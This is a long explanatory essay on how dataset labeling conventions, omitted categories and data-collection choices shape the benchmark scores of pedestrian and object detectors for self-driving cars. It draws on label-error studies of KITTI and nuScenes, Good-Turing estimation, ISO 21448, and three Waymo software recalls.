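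A detector can score lower on another dataset even when it finds objects equally well, because two organizations may draw their bounding boxes by different rules and the detector follows the rules it learned. The lower score still shows that the original score depended on something the second dataset does not share.

### Lower scores, same ranking

Defenders of benchmarks accept that scores fall on new data, but point out that the models usually keep the same ranking. If the better of two models on the old test is also better on the new one, the old test has measured a real difference between them.

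The best-known evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). The researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they ran similar searches on Flickr, selected photographs uploaded in a similar period, and hired workers on the same online platform to check the labels. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers did the labeling that students had done for the original. The team then tested a decade of published models.

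Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The top ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Yet the order hardly changed. On ImageNet, the model in first place moved to third and the one in fourth place moved to first, while the models in 21st, 30th and 64th place stayed where they were. The relation was close enough for a straight line:

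- ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2
- CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

Recht and colleagues ruled out sampling error as the cause of the drop in accuracy, since for 10,000 images it accounts for only about one percentage point either way. Overuse of the old test sets was also an unlikely cause, because later models had more opportunity to adapt to them but lost less accuracy than earlier models did. The remaining explanation was a difference between the old and new images. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, models scored almost exactly the same as on the original ImageNet test set.

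Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the ImageNet drop to how the new test set was built. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new images by how often workers confirmed the label, and errors in measuring this frequency biased the match. After a correction for this bias, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. This makes the models look less fragile. It also means that a careful team working from good documentation unintentionally shifted the scores by several points when it tried to reproduce a test set.

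In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different from it, and trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on earlier designs by about as much as it had on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt contrast this stability with absolute accuracy, which typically drops sharply even when a dataset changes only a little.

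Given this result, a carmaker choosing between two network designs can train both on its own recordings, compare them on its own test set, and have some confidence that the better one will also be better elsewhere. The mapping study supports this, since the ranking of the methods stayed largely the same after the split by place, even where their scores fell by more than half.

However, ImageNot compares designs that are retrained from scratch on each dataset, so it does not show how an already trained network will perform in a new place. According to *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), which cites earlier work, rankings are stable only if all the models were trained on the same data. Detectors from two suppliers have normally been trained on different data. Rankings can also reverse when the scores are close, as they did for the lifting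 methods.

Test data recorded together with the training data can rank detectors correctly without showing whether any of them is good enough. Suppose three detectors have error rates of 2%, 3% and 4% on test images from the same source as the training data, and 8%, 12% and 16% on the road. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the company will pick the best detector. But if a safety requirement calls for an error rate below 5%, all three detectors meet it on the test images and none meets it on the road.

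The company also cannot use a straight line like those above to estimate its score on the road from its test score. An old accuracy of 83%, which is at the edge of the range for both collections, corresponds to a new accuracy of about 72% by the ImageNet formula and about 68% by the CIFAR-10 formula. The numbers in each formula come from the new test set, so the company would have to collect new data before it could calculate an estimate.

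When accuracy is high, a small drop can mean a large increase in errors. The best CIFAR-10 model kept first place when its accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

A ranking also cannot reveal a fault that all the detectors share. If every detector was trained on labels that leave out children between parked vans, a company can rank the detectors correctly and still buy one that fails to detect those children.

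## Labels shared by training and testing

A carmaker that wants a harder test can record in a new city with new cameras. But if the same annotators label the new images with the same rulebook, the training and test labels still follow the same rules. The new recordings may reduce the distance between source and road in the error limit, but they leave the label disagreement unchanged.

### From an annotation rule to a score

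Annotators need rules for which objects get their own box and what to do with the rest. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) describes how four widely used datasets handle this. In COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, annotators could cover a dense group with one crowd region instead of boxing each person. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, has separate labels for groups of people and groups of bicycles. Pascal VOC, another photograph collection, flags some objects as difficult. KITTI, a set of driving recordings from 2012, has "don't care" regions, which contain objects that nobody labeled.

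Each of these rules affects a detector twice. During training, a box around an unlabeled pedestrian increases the loss, so the parameter updates lower the network's confidence in such boxes. During testing, the evaluation program counts such a box as a false detection.

Suppose the test images show 1,000 visible pedestrians and the labels omit 80 of them. One detector finds all 1,000, but the evaluation program counts 80 of its detections as false, so its precision is 92%. Another detector misses only the 80 unlabeled people and scores higher, with 100% precision. Both have 100% recall because the program calculates recall from the 920 labels.

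The result depends on how the annotators treated the 80:

| Treatment of the 80 pedestrians | Detector that finds all 1,000 | Detector that misses the 80 |
|---|---|---|
| A box for each | precision 100%, recall 100% | precision 100%, recall 92% |
| No mark | precision 92%, recall 100% | precision 100%, recall 100% |
| A region that the evaluation skips | precision 100%, recall 100% | precision 100%, recall 100% |

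Skipping a region during scoring is fairer than leaving the people in it unlabeled, because a detector that finds them isn't penalized. But the score then doesn't show that the better detector found people the other one missed. If the engineers don't also exclude these regions from training, the network still learns to treat the people in them as background.

Average precision also depends on how the detector ranks its detections by confidence. If the detector that finds everyone spreads the 80 unlabeled people evenly over its confidence range, its precision is about 92% at every cut-off and its average precision is about 92. If it gives those 80 its lowest confidence values, all 920 labeled pedestrians rank above the first detection counted as false, and its average precision is 100. A detector therefore scores higher when it gives low confidence to the people the annotators left out. Training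 encourages this if a rule excluded those people, as with the child between the vans, but has little such effect if annotators overlooked them at random.

Annotation habits also vary between datasets. In *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues (2024) plotted where the labeled boxes in six driving datasets lie around the recording car. The plots differ in range, density and number of boxes, and the researchers attribute these differences to how each dataset was annotated. They argue for a standard annotation process. A standard would make scores easier to compare, but anything it omitted would affect every dataset that followed it.

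### Labeling four datasets again

To find out how much real labels omit, Penquitt and colleagues had crowd workers relabel images from all four datasets. For each image and category, three annotators in turn placed a point on every object that might belong to the category. Each could see the earlier points and add missing ones, and all were told to mark objects even when unsure. Two annotators then drew or corrected a box around each point.

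At least 11 annotators looked at each box and chose a category or "can't solve". The shares of their votes form a *soft label*. If nine of 11 people see a pedestrian, the object counts as 82% pedestrian. Unclear objects received more votes, sometimes 44. Experts removed duplicate boxes, and the new labels included an object if more than half of its votes went to one category. The annotators looked only for the categories each dataset already had, so other types of object stayed unlabeled.

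The researchers bought 5,000 hours of relabeling from a provider in India at €4.50 an hour, for a total of €22,500. This covered about 27,500 images, some only partly. They could not afford to relabel COCO's roughly 118,000 training images.

Three experts then checked a sample of 600 images from each dataset (the 500 validation images for Cityscapes) for visible objects that the original or new labels had missed.

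| Dataset | Original labels | New labels | Increase | Objects missing from original | Objects missing from new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The COCO figures are hard to reconcile. If the original labels missed only 13.1% of the objects, relabeling could hardly add 40%. The experts and the crowd workers may have counted objects in crowded scenes differently.

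The new labels are better but still lack more than a tenth of KITTI's visible objects. KITTI's original labels contained 849 boxes with no counterpart among the new ones. The researchers reviewed these boxes and accepted 594, so the crowd workers had overlooked several hundred objects that the original annotators had found.

Missing objects were the most common error in the original labels of all four datasets. In KITTI, Penquitt and colleagues counted 22,710 missing objects, 7,167 badly placed boxes and 1,026 wrong categories. A reviewer can correct the wrong categories and many of the badly placed boxes by checking the existing boxes one by one, but has to search the whole image to find missing objects.

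Penquitt and colleagues found no explicit labeling policy for KITTI or COCO, so they wrote their own guidelines after inspecting the existing labels closely. They therefore had to infer the rules from the same examples they were checking.

### The same images under two sets of labels

The researchers then scored six detectors against both the original and the new labels. KITTI's organizers keep the official test labels secret, so Penquitt and colleagues divided the 7,481 publicly labeled images into 5,984 for training and 1,497 for validation. The appendix implies that the KITTI scores come from the 1,497 validation images.

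Three of the detectors had been trained on KITTI's original labels. The other three are *open-vocabulary* detectors, which look for whatever a text prompt names, and the researchers used them without training them on KITTI. The average precision in this comparison is stricter than the version described earlier because it also averages over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%. For the new labels, it includes only objects on which at least 80% of the votes agreed.

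| Detector | Trained on KITTI | Original labels | New labels | Large objects, original | Large objects, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | yes | 78.5 | 27.3 | 80.2 | 44.4 |
| YOLOv8-L | yes | 74.7 | 26.7 | 77.5 | 41.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | yes | 65.3 | 26.7 | 67.2 | 40.0 |
| Grounding DINO | no | 29.2 | 39.4 | 36.2 | 67.5 |
| YOLOv8-World v2 | no | 19.9 | 24.4 | 24.7 | 44.4 |
| OWL-ViT | no | 9.3 | 9.6 | 19.2 | 27.1 |

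The results on real images followed the same pattern as the 1,000-pedestrian example. The detectors trained on KITTI lost between 39 and 51 points, while Grounding DINO gained 10. Penquitt and colleagues think the open-vocabulary detectors improved because some detections previously counted as false were real objects that now had labels.

However, missing objects cannot explain the whole change, because the scores also moved sharply on large objects, which the original annotators seldom missed. Part of the reason seems to be how the two groups of annotators drew their boxes. Grounding DINO's score rose from 51.3 to 57.3 when the required overlap was 50%, and from 29.5 to 44.8 when it was 75%. Added objects alone would probably have raised both scores by similar amounts, so the much larger gain at 75% suggests that the new boxes fit Grounding DINO's more closely than the original ones did.

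The averaging also gives rare categories a lot of weight. In the held-out images, the number of labeled sitting people rose from 40 to 229, and this category counts as much toward the average as cars, of which there are thousands.

The KITTI-trained detectors had learned KITTI's way of labeling, and the held-out images were labeled the same way. Penquitt and colleagues describe the detectors as overfitted, but if the detectors had merely memorized their training images, they would also have done badly on the held-out images under the original labels, where RT-DETR-L scored 78.5.

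Retraining provides the clearest evidence of this. The researchers trained the same three designs on the new labels and compared them with the versions trained on the original labels.

| Detector | Change when scored on KITTI's original labels | Change when scored on the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | −44.0 | +34.1 |
| YOLOv8-L | −43.4 | +27.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | −36.3 | +28.6 |

A company would reject the retrained detectors as much worse if it tested them with the original labels, and welcome them as much better if it used the new ones. In both cases, the detector whose training labels match the test labels scores higher. Penquitt and colleagues acknowledge that an independent judgment would require a third set of labels or a different task. On Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, where the two sets of labels are much more alike, retraining changed scores by at most 2.7 points.

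### Rankings and the exception of KITTI

The scores changed much more than the rankings, which Penquitt and colleagues call largely stable. This agrees with the earlier findings on rebuilt test sets. On COCO, every detector's score fell, but none moved by more than one place. On Pascal VOC, only the third- and fourth-place detectors swapped. The rankings changed more on Cityscapes, where Grounding DINO rose from fourth to second and RT-DETR-L dropped from first to third, although only four points had separated the top four under the original labels.

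On KITTI, changing the labels moved Grounding DINO from fourth place to first. It went from trailing RT-DETR-L by 49 points to leading it by 12. A carmaker choosing between these two detectors would therefore pick a different one depending on which labels it used.

The three KITTI-trained detectors kept their order, except that the last two tied, but the gap between the best and the worst shrank from 13.2 points to 0.6. RT-DETR-L's higher score had come mostly from imitating KITTI's labels more closely, so it would have been a poor reason to pay extra for that detector.

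This pattern is what one would expect if rankings are stable only among models with the same training data.

### Mistakes and conventions

Many of the 22,710 missing objects lie in "don't care" regions, which KITTI's annotators left unlabeled on purpose, and many are tiny, so it would be unfair to call them all annotator errors. The count falls steeply when both groups are excluded. The percentages below are relative to all 39,597 original labels.

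| Objects counted as missing from KITTI | Whole image | Outside "don't care" regions |
|---|---|---|
| Any size, at least 50% of votes | 22,710 (57.4%) | 6,650 (16.8%) |
| At least 40 pixels high, at least 80% of votes | 961 (2.4%) | 397 (1.0%) |

About 71% of the missing objects were in "don't care" regions. Under the strict setting, which leaves out small and doubtful objects, the missing share is only 2.4%, even with "don't care" regions included. This figure is the number of missing large objects divided by the number of original labels of every size, so the share among large objects alone must be higher. It is also not directly comparable to the fall in the detectors' scores, which covers objects of all sizes.

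Labeling conventions explain much of COCO's increase too. Labeled carrots rose by 450% and books by 177%, because the original annotators had often marked only a few items in a bowl or on a shelf, or drawn one box around them all. The 51.5% increase in labeled people is more worrying for a pedestrian detector, though crowd regions account for some of it.

The same group had already examined KITTI's pedestrians in more detail in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025). They rechecked the same number of images, 1,497, with 896 original pedestrian labels. To decide whether an object was a pedestrian, they asked whether it was a real human and whether that person was standing or walking. They then multiplied the shares of votes for the two answers to get the probability that the object was a pedestrian.

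On the same images, the original labels lacked 42 pedestrians under the strictest rule for who counts, 228 under an intermediate rule (a minimum height of 25 pixels and no "don't care" regions), and 683 under the loosest. These are about 4%, 20% and 43% of labeled and missing pedestrians combined, so the 8% in the invented example is within the range for a real dataset.

Anyone reviewing the annotators' work has to check whether they followed the labeling rules. But a rule may not suit the intended behavior even if every annotator followed it. A company building a slow campus shuttle may reasonably ignore people who appear 20 pixels tall, while a company building a highway car may need to detect them.

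### Missing vehicles in commercial labels

Before the re-annotation study, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) found similar gaps in driving data. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* examined recordings annotated by commercial labeling companies, including Lyft's public Level 5 dataset, which researchers had used to develop models and run competitions. Kang and colleagues searched the dataset's 46 validation scenes by hand and found label errors in 32. The errors included unlabeled vehicles that were moving and within 20 meters of the recording car.

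The figure of 32 is a count of scenes with at least one error, so it doesn't show what share of the objects had no label. Kang and colleagues say there were too many errors to count box by box, but they made a full count for one 15-second scene from an internal collection and found 24 objects that the annotators had missed throughout.

To find such objects faster, they built a tool called Fixy. It takes the boxes that a trained detector produces on lidar data and links boxes of the same object across successive moments into a *track*. It discards every track that contains a human label and ranks the rest by how ordinary their size and speed are, using the existing labels to learn what is ordinary. A steady, car-sized track with no human label is probably a car that the annotators missed.

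In the 15-second scene, 18 of the 24 missing objects were among Fixy's ten highest-ranked candidates for each category. On the Lyft scenes with errors, 69% of Fixy's top ten candidates were real omissions, compared with 32% to 39% for a hand-written rule that checks predictions for consistency over time. Fixy also found a motorcycle that both the labeling company and an internal audit had missed. It was close to the recording car and visible for less than a second between other vehicles.

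Fixy can find a missed object only if the detector detects it and it resembles what annotators labeled before. Both conditions depend on existing labels. Fixy works well for a motorcycle that one annotator overlooked, because other annotators had labeled plenty of motorcycles. It would be much less likely to find people whom a rule had excluded from all the training data.

### When a model proposes the labels

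Labeling by hand is slow. In their 2025 study, Penquitt and colleagues needed an average of 44 seconds for each pedestrian box, not counting the time to check what was in it. *Automatic labeling* saves much of this work. A detector trained on earlier labels proposes boxes for new images, and people accept, correct or delete them. Developers then train and test the next detector on the resulting labels.

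Suppose the carmaker labels the 1,000 pedestrians this way, and its current detector proposes boxes for 920 of them. If reviewers only judge the proposed boxes, the labels will omit 80 people even if every judgment is correct. If reviewers also search each image and find half of those 80, the labels will omit 40. The next detector can miss those 40 without lowering its test score.

Reviewers may also accept proposals too readily. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) measured this *confirmation bias*. In the normal procedure, annotators saw a suggested category for each box. Eleven annotators also categorized, without suggestions, a sample of 1,000 objects from each dataset and from each broad group of COCO categories. The table gives the average share of votes for the suggested category.

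| Objects | With suggestion | Without suggestion | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen items | 90.2% | 73.4% | +16.8 |
| COCO, accessories | 91.4% | 77.2% | +14.2 |
| Pascal VOC | 91.5% | 84.5% | +7.0 |
| Cityscapes | 88.8% | 82.7% | +6.1 |
| COCO, people | 87.6% | 88.3% | −0.7 |
| KITTI | 86.8% | 88.6% | −1.8 |

The bias was large for kitchen items, where a bowl seen from above can look like a cup. There was none for people in COCO or for the objects in KITTI. This is encouraging for pedestrian detection, but the suggestions came from other annotators, not a model, so the experiment didn't test automatic labeling directly. It also measured only how annotators name an object inside a box, not whether they notice an object without one. Removing the suggestion roughly doubled the time each answer took, which gives a company a financial reason to keep it.

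A second model catches more of the first model's omissions when the two miss different objects. In one part of the 2025 study, Penquitt and colleagues tested how many of 330 missing or badly placed pedestrian labels in KITTI two detectors could reveal. YOLOX found 186 and Cascade R-CNN found 260, so they missed 144 and 70. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 31 of the 330 (70 × 144/330). If YOLOX missed every faulty label that Cascade R-CNN missed, both would have missed 70, and adding YOLOX would have revealed nothing new. The totals fit either case, so we can't tell from them how many faulty labels both detectors missed, only that it was at most 70.

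The 2026 study offers better evidence that a detector inherits blind spots from its labels. Penquitt and colleagues searched for errors in KITTI's labels with Cascade R-CNN, which was trained on KITTI, and Grounding DINO, which was not. They counted every confident detection without a matching label as a candidate error. At the cut-off that gave the best balance for each detector, 57% of Grounding DINO's candidates were real label errors, and they covered 62% of all the errors. For Cascade R-CNN, the figures were 28% and 30%.

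The two detectors differ in design as well as in training data, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. But Cascade R-CNN was the stronger detector by the usual measure, with an average precision of 54.3 against KITTI's original labels, compared with 25.2 for Grounding DINO. It still found only half as many of the errors in those labels.

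## What the collectors did not think to record

The annotators who relabeled KITTI and three other datasets looked only for the categories each dataset already had, so they could add an overlooked pedestrian but not a kind of road user outside those categories. A dataset can lack something for three reasons. The recording cars may never have encountered the situation, or nobody kept the recording. The recording may exist, but the category list has no entry for what it shows. Or annotators may have labeled it, but the benchmark leaves that category out of the score.

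Abrecht and colleagues note that nobody foresaw electric scooters. Many detection datasets don't include them, so a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. If a company records new images after scooters appear but keeps its old labeling rules, the riders are in the images but have no category of their own. nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, has a category for scooters and similar devices, called "personal mobility", but its detection benchmark doesn't score it.

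Misclassifying an object can be dangerous even if the detector draws the box in the right place. Moving pedestrians in nuScenes average 1.3 meters per second. If a car classifies a scooter rider as a pedestrian and uses that average speed, it will predict about 4 meters of travel in three seconds, but a rider going 20 kilometers per hour covers almost 17.

### From 23 categories to ten

The documentation of nuScenes's categories shows both of the later omissions. Annotators sorted objects into 23 classes. The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, explains that the dataset's makers then merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which left ten classes for the detection benchmark. Nine of the original 23 have no counterpart among the ten. *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card that reproduces the dataset's statistics, gives the number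 of boxes in each.

| Annotated class left out of the detection benchmark | Boxes |
|---|---|
| Pushable or pullable objects, such as shopping carts | 24,605 |
| Debris | 3,016 |
| Bicycle racks | 2,713 |
| Strollers | 1,072 |
| Animals | 787 |
| Police vehicles | 638 |
| Wheelchairs | 503 |
| Personal mobility devices | 395 |
| Ambulances | 49 |
| Total | 33,778 |

The nine excluded classes contain 2.9% of the 1,166,187 boxes on the card. The 10,000-box cut-off explains eight of the exclusions, but not that of pushable and pullable objects, which have more than twice as many boxes as bicycles, a class the benchmark scores. The supplement gives no separate reason for leaving them out.

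Some classes below the cut-off stayed in because the makers merged them into larger ones. The benchmark's pedestrian class combines 208,240 boxes for adults with 9,161 for construction workers, 2,066 for children and 727 for police officers. The full category list also puts wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices under "pedestrian", but the makers left these three out of the scored class. The usual scoring rules therefore handle wheelchair users as if nobody had labeled them, and a network trained only on the ten scored classes learns to treat them as background.

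Children merged into the pedestrian class still count toward its score, but they account for only 0.9% of its boxes. If the test images have the same proportions, a detector that misses every child loses less than one percentage point of recall. A separate score for children would reveal this failure. The benchmark does score construction vehicles separately, and on the test set the lidar detector PointPillars had an average precision of 4.1 for them, compared with 68.4 for cars.

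There are good reasons to leave very rare classes out of the score. nuScenes labels two moments per second in 20-second scenes, so its 49 ambulance boxes could come from as few as two ambulances, and a score based on so few would be almost meaningless. The makers also published the labels for all 23 classes, so a company that cares about wheelchair users can calculate its own score for them. Of the three omissions, this is the easiest to repair, because anyone can find it by comparing the list of labeled classes with the list of scored ones.

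Missing categories take more thought to find. The 23 classes include rigid and bendy buses but no school bus, so a school bus in the Boston recordings would get the same label whether or not its red lights were flashing. There is also no class for road signs or standing water, and the annotators didn't label bicycles in racks individually.

A later extension, Panoptic nuScenes, gave a category to every lidar point. By the data card's counts, the original 23 classes cover only about 7% of these points. The extension added classes for roads, sidewalks and vegetation, but put 16% of all points into a single class called "manmade". Every point can therefore have a label even if the categories don't include a distinction that matters to a driver.

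### Recordings that nobody keeps

Every collection plan also leaves things out before annotation begins. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) describe in *nuScenes Revisited* how they and others at the company Motional made the nuScenes dataset. They selected 1,000 scenes from 83 logs. They cut the top 300 of 1,200 pixel rows from every camera image, because that part is generally not relevant to driving. They discarded the whole scene if the sensors' timing did not match well enough. They also deleted boxes with no lidar or radar points, since these objects were probably hidden or distant.

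All of these choices are reasonable, but someone who has only the published files can't check them. If a low branch or a swinging load appeared only in the top quarter of an image, it is missing from those files.

To protect people's privacy in nuImages, a companion dataset of 93,000 labeled images, the team reviewed the 1,000 images with the largest pedestrian boxes and removed about 50 in which pedestrians were close to the camera. The removed images are a tiny share of the dataset, but the ones from the front camera show pedestrians close to the car, where a detector's mistakes are especially dangerous.

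Carmakers face a larger version of this selection problem. A fleet of customers' cars produces far more video than the company can transmit or label, so software in each car saves a short clip only when some condition, called a *trigger*, is met. For the pedestrian detector, the software might save a clip when the driver brakes hard, when the detector's confidence is close to the cut-off, or when a box flickers on and off. Engineers write each trigger with a known problem in mind.

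None of these triggers would catch the child between the parked vans if the child stays there and the driver passes without braking. The detector has learned to ignore people who are mostly hidden, so it reports an empty gap with high confidence and no flickering. Even with a million cars on the road, the company might receive no clip of this situation.

Recording triggers differ in how much they depend on the detector. A hard-braking trigger depends on the driver's reaction, so it can capture events that the engineers never imagined, provided that the driver noticed them and braked sharply. A trigger based on the detector's uncertainty captures only cases in which the detector is unsure.

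For nuImages, the team chose about 75% of the images by the second kind of method. They looked for images on which a detector was uncertain, focusing on rare classes such as bicycles, on rain, snow and night, and on an even spread over places and times. These priorities are sensible, but they reflect problems the team already knew about. The team sampled the remaining 25% uniformly to keep the dataset representative and avoid strong biases. Uniform sampling can pick up things nobody thought to look for, but it is unlikely to catch rare ones.

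### Why the data show no sign of the gap

A company cannot discover situations that nobody recorded by analyzing its dataset more closely, for the same reason that the files could not supply the missing terms of the error limit. If horse-drawn carts are common where the company sells its cars but absent from its recordings, the files look the same as they would if no such carts existed.

When a situation has no category, the evidence of it is only in the images, not the labels. A scooter rider labeled "pedestrian" counts as one more pedestrian in the number of labels per class, the table of errors by class and the average precision. If the annotators drew no box, the rider counts as background. The company could search the images directly, for example with software that groups similar shapes, and might find a useful cluster of people standing on small platforms. But every large dataset contains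 thousands of such clusters, including people with umbrellas and people in red coats. Someone has to decide that scooters need their own category and umbrellas don't, based on how scooters move and what the car should do about them.

### Estimating the probability of something new

Statisticians can still answer the narrower question of how often the same collection process would produce something new if it continued. The standard method is the *Good-Turing estimate*, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing. The estimated probability that the next observation will be of a type not yet seen is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations.

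Suppose the carmaker sorts 1,000,000 events from its recordings into types, such as "cyclist overtakes on the right" or "ball rolls into the road", and 120 types occur only once. The estimated share of future events whose type is absent from those recordings is 120/1,000,000, or 0.012%, so the company should expect about 1,200 such events in the next 10 million. The number of new types may be smaller, because several of these events can share a type.

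Types that occur once are informative about types that don't occur at all because they show how often an event is new to a collection of all the others. Almost every event in the million has a type that also appears among the other 999,999. The exceptions are the 120 events that were the only examples of their types. Each of these would have been new to a collection that contained all the others.

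The formula follows from the same idea. Let type i have probability pᵢ, and let n be the number of independent events. The chance that a type is still unseen after n events is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected total probability of unseen types is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all types. A type occurs exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number that occur once. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected total probability of unseen types after n − 1 events. With a million events, the difference between n and n − 1 doesn't matter.

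The estimate is general because the company doesn't need to know how many types exist or how probable they are. But it does need a list of types, which it writes itself. If the engineers decide that 90 of the 120 single events belong to broader types they have already seen, only 30 single events remain. The table shows how the estimate changes as the engineers merge or divide categories while the recordings and the road stay the same.

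| How the engineers sort the same 1,000,000 events | Types seen once | Estimated probability of a new type | Expected events of new types in the next 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 120 | 0.012% | 1,200 |
| 90 of the single events join broader, existing types | 30 | 0.003% | 300 |
| All 120 go into one type called "other" | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Every event is a type of its own | 1,000,000 | 100% | 10,000,000 |

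The last row is absurd but not strictly wrong, since no two moments on a road are identical. A useful list falls between the extremes and separates events that require the car to behave differently. Engineers can't choose that level of detail from the counts alone. If they merge scooter riders into "pedestrian", the estimate falls, but the car still mispredicts where the rider will be.

The estimate also assumes that events are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but driving data are far from independent. If a recording car passes one parade with 40 people on stilts, and the company counts each person as an event, "person on stilts" occurs 40 times and no longer counts as a type seen once, even though the company encountered stilts on a single occasion. This makes the estimate too low. Counting whole encounters instead of people or frames helps, but encounters on the same street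 on the same day are still related.

Recorded events can't be used to estimate how often a car will meet something new once traffic changes. No count of events recorded before electric scooters went on sale could have predicted how common they would become. Triggers that choose which clips to save cause a similar problem, because the saved clips no longer reflect how often events happen on the road. Even without these problems, the estimate applies only to the source of the data, so a million events from three cities are no basis for estimating how often a car in the mountains will meet something new.

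The estimate also does not distinguish harmless from dangerous novelty. The expected 1,200 events might all be unusual hats that the detector handles correctly, or they might include a few people it fails to detect.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

That distinction is central to ISO 21448, the standard for the *safety of the intended functionality*. It covers systems that work as built but are still dangerous because their design or perception is not good enough for some situation, whereas ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. Abrecht and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they can cause hazardous behavior. For the pedestrian detector, the four areas might contain the following.

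| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult crosses in daylight, and the detector finds her | A person in dark clothing crosses at night, and engineers know that the detector often misses him |
| Unknown | A new design of stroller that nobody tested, which the detector handles correctly | A scooter rider, before anyone at the company has thought of scooters |

The table describes what the developers know at one moment. Once someone writes down the scooter rider, that scenario is known. Engineers try to move scenarios out of both hazardous areas by discovering the unknown ones and then improving the system or restricting where it operates. The standard requires them to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. It also requires them to keep monitoring the system in the field, both to check their estimate of that risk and because the world changes.

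A high score on a held-out test set mostly reflects performance on known scenarios, because the categories and annotation rules come from what the developers already know. A test image can contain an unknown scenario, but it counts toward the score like any other image, so the company learns about the scenario only if somebody looks at the image and notices it.

The standard also distinguishes the steps that lead from a situation to an accident. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a road sign that requires drivers to stop but that the network has never seen. The sign is the *triggering condition*. It activates a weakness in the network, which fails to identify the sign, and the car may then drive on. But if the network mistakes it for a different sign that also means stop, the car stops and no hazard follows. Even when the network recognizes a situation correctly, the car can still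 do the wrong thing if the car's rules for that situation are wrong.

### Three recalls of robotaxi software

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled its driving software three times between December 2025 and June 2026. For each recall it had to file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. These reports describe real failures on public roads, and readers can use them to separate, at least roughly, faults in recognition from faults in required behavior. The reports do not disclose what Waymo's training or test data contained, so nobody can tell from them whether Waymo had enough recordings of school buses, floods or roadworks.

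The first recall covered 3,067 vehicles that could pass a school bus while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, then drove on too early. Waymo had designed the software not to obstruct priority vehicles, including public and school buses. In August 2025 it released a version with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. This version sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the path.

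The fault Waymo described was in the required behavior, not in recognition. The cars had begun to yield to the bus, but the software ranked staying out of a priority vehicle's way above waiting for children to get on or off. That rule had been in the software before August, but it caused this problem only in combination with the new predictions. To remedy this, Waymo changed the priority so that the car stays where it is.

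The second recall, of 3,791 vehicles, concerned flooded roads. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The car may not have detected how deep the water was, but it had detected enough to classify the lane as possibly impassable. The fault again lay in the required behavior, which allowed the car to slow when it should have stopped.

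Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the cars' operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they may drive. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. The report, filed in May, lists this as an interim remedy while the final one is developed. Narrowing the domain avoids the scenario without requiring the cars to handle it any better.

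Only the third recall clearly involves recognition. It covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that Waymo submitted in July describes two groups of events. On April 11 and 19, six cars in Phoenix did not recognize ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributed this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognize the construction zone.

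| Recall | Recognition | Required behavior |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Not at fault in Waymo's account | At fault: the car moved to avoid obstructing a priority vehicle |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Worked: the car detected the water | At fault: the car slowed but did not stop |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | At fault in Phoenix, possibly in the Bay Area | Possibly at fault in the Bay Area |

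The construction zones also show why the choice of categories matters. A detector can find every cone and still not report that a lane is closed, because the closure depends on how the cones are arranged. nuScenes, for example, has a category for cones but none for closed lanes. Waymo's report does not say whether the cars in the Bay Area had detected the cones.

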